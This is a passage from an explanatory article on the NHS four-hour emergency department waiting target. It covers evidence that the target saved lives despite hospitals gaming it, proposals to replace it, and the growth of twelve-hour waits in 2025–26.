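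However, doctors can see much about a patient that is missing from these records. The patients' age, sex, medical history and means of arrival together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in who died. Gruber and colleagues reply that doctors had little opportunity to choose which patients to hurry, because a typical department had only three or four patients near the deadline at once and about as many doctors on duty. Also, if doctors had simply hurried the healthier patients, deaths from cancer should have fallen along with deaths from stroke, heart disease and lung disease, but cancer deaths did not change significantly.

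The estimate could also be wrong if the target changed the care of patients who had already missed the deadline. The expected risk for the patients who moved comes from people who left later, so Gruber and colleagues have to assume that the target did not affect the care of anyone who stayed longer than about 4 hours 20 minutes. If staff neglected patients who had missed the deadline, and some died as a result, the expected risk would be too high and the target would appear to save more lives than it did. The cancer result can't rule this out, because neglect in an emergency department would also do most harm to people with urgent conditions.

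Most of the checks concerned patients who had just arrived. Gruber and colleagues found that when many patients were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours waited longer, evidently because doctors were taking time from them to deal with patients near the deadline. New arrivals who were likely to leave within three hours did not wait longer. A similar test on patients who had already waited five or six hours would address the more worrying possibility.

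### Why patients could benefit despite the gaming

The best-supported explanation is that waiting is itself dangerous for some patients, so a hospital that really shortened waits improved survival whatever its motive. Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses and found that in the more severe groups, the target reduced waits by more and prevented more deaths, but did not increase admissions by more. They also found that the target led to fewer extra admissions on days when the wards were full than on other days, but reduced deaths by about as much. Both results suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives.

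The death rate fell most among patients with sepsis and stroke, for whom fast treatment is known to matter. More than half of the time saved came before treatment began. The rest came from shorter treatment in the emergency department, which let patients reach a specialist sooner. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics website, this evidence about the mechanism is not causal, since severe diagnoses differ from mild ones in many ways besides the wait.

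In an emergency department, the patient whose wait is measured is usually the one who benefits from ending it. By contrast, Bevan and Hood describe a major hospital that met its limit on eye clinic waits for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The hospital neglected unmeasured work in favour of measured work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor does.

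There is little evidence that other performance measures stopped hospitals from neglecting quality. The star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, but Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. The ratings also ended almost six years before the mortality data begin. Patients still received as many treatments in the emergency department as they would have without the target, and slightly more tests. The professional standards of doctors and nurses may explain this better than any official measure.

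There is better evidence that hospitals could rarely meet the target by falsifying records, at least by 2011. The target required 95 per cent of patients to leave within four hours, so a hospital could not ignore many of them, and the digit test suggests that few recorded times were false. Falsification may have been more common in the early years, given the gap between the official figures and the patient survey.

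### Proposals to replace the target

By December 2019 only 79.8 per cent of patients were leaving within four hours, and the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, suggested that the government might scrap the target. A review by NHS England, which runs the health service, had proposed measuring four things instead:

- the time until a first clinical assessment
- the time until emergency treatment for the most serious conditions
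- the average wait of all patients
- the use of same-day emergency care to avoid overnight stays.

The case for change was reasonable. A measure of average waits has no deadline, so a hospital gains as much by cutting a wait from twelve hours to eleven as from four and a half to three and a half. A separate measure for sepsis, heart attacks and strokes would focus on the patients who seem to benefit most from fast treatment. The IFS accepts that this might save at least as many lives as the existing target.

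The main worry about targets for specific conditions is that staff often don't know which patients have them. Someone with an early stroke may seem merely dizzy. Under the four-hour target, staff have to hurry that patient along with everyone else, whereas a target for confirmed strokes applies only after someone has recognized the stroke. Hospitals could also change the recorded diagnosis to improve their results. The IFS adds that there is little evidence on what the average wait should be. A hospital could reduce its average by treating sprained ankles faster, without helping anyone in danger.

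Fourteen hospital trusts began testing the new measures in May 2019 and stopped reporting their four-hour results during the trial. This removed the pressure of the old target but made it harder for outsiders to see whether waits at those hospitals were getting longer. The new measures did not replace the four-hour target.

### Twelve-hour waits in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals are now so far below the 95 per cent target that the government has set easier interim goals. For 2025–26 NHS England asked them to reach 78 per cent by March 2026 and to increase the share of patients who left within 12 hours.

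Progress has been slow, according to the National Audit Office's September 2026 press release, *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. Emma Wilkinson (2026), in *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised*, reports that performance against the four-hour target has gradually improved in recent years, but the share of patients who wait 12 hours or more has tripled since the Covid pandemic. More than 1.7 million people waited that long.

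NHS England's announcement that month, *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026), was more positive. But the number of patients dealt with within four hours can reach a record even when the share does not. If visits rise from 1,000 to 1,100 and the share on time falls from 76 to 75 per cent, the number on time rises from 760 to 825. NHS England again publicized better results in November. Lister (2026) called the improvement very small in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, an article for a campaigning website. In response to that month's statistics, the Health Foundation warned about the coming months in *Urgent and emergency care already experiencing record demand ahead of difficult winter* (2026).

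The four-hour target may be contributing to the longest waits. Once a patient has been in the department for four hours, waiting another eight does not change the hospital's score. A manager who is short of staff can improve the score by helping someone who has waited three and a half hours before someone who has waited eleven. When hospitals had to get 95 per cent of patients out on time, they could meet the target with up to 5 per cent waiting indefinitely. The 78 per cent target raises that share to 22 per cent.

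A shortage of beds could produce the same pattern without any gaming, because the people who wait longest are often those who need a ward bed. If beds are the whole problem, patients who don't need one should leave at a steady rate before and after four hours. If staff are favouring patients who can still leave within four hours, departures should fall sharply just after the deadline, even among those going home.

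The IFS thought the target worked well "at least when hospitals are broadly meeting the standard". The mortality study covers only a period when most hospitals were doing so, so its estimate of lives saved may not apply in 2026. A 12-hour goal gives hospitals a reason to attend to patients who have already waited more than four hours, but not to those who have waited more than 12. Counting the total hours that patients spend beyond four would give hospitals credit for shortening any of these waits.
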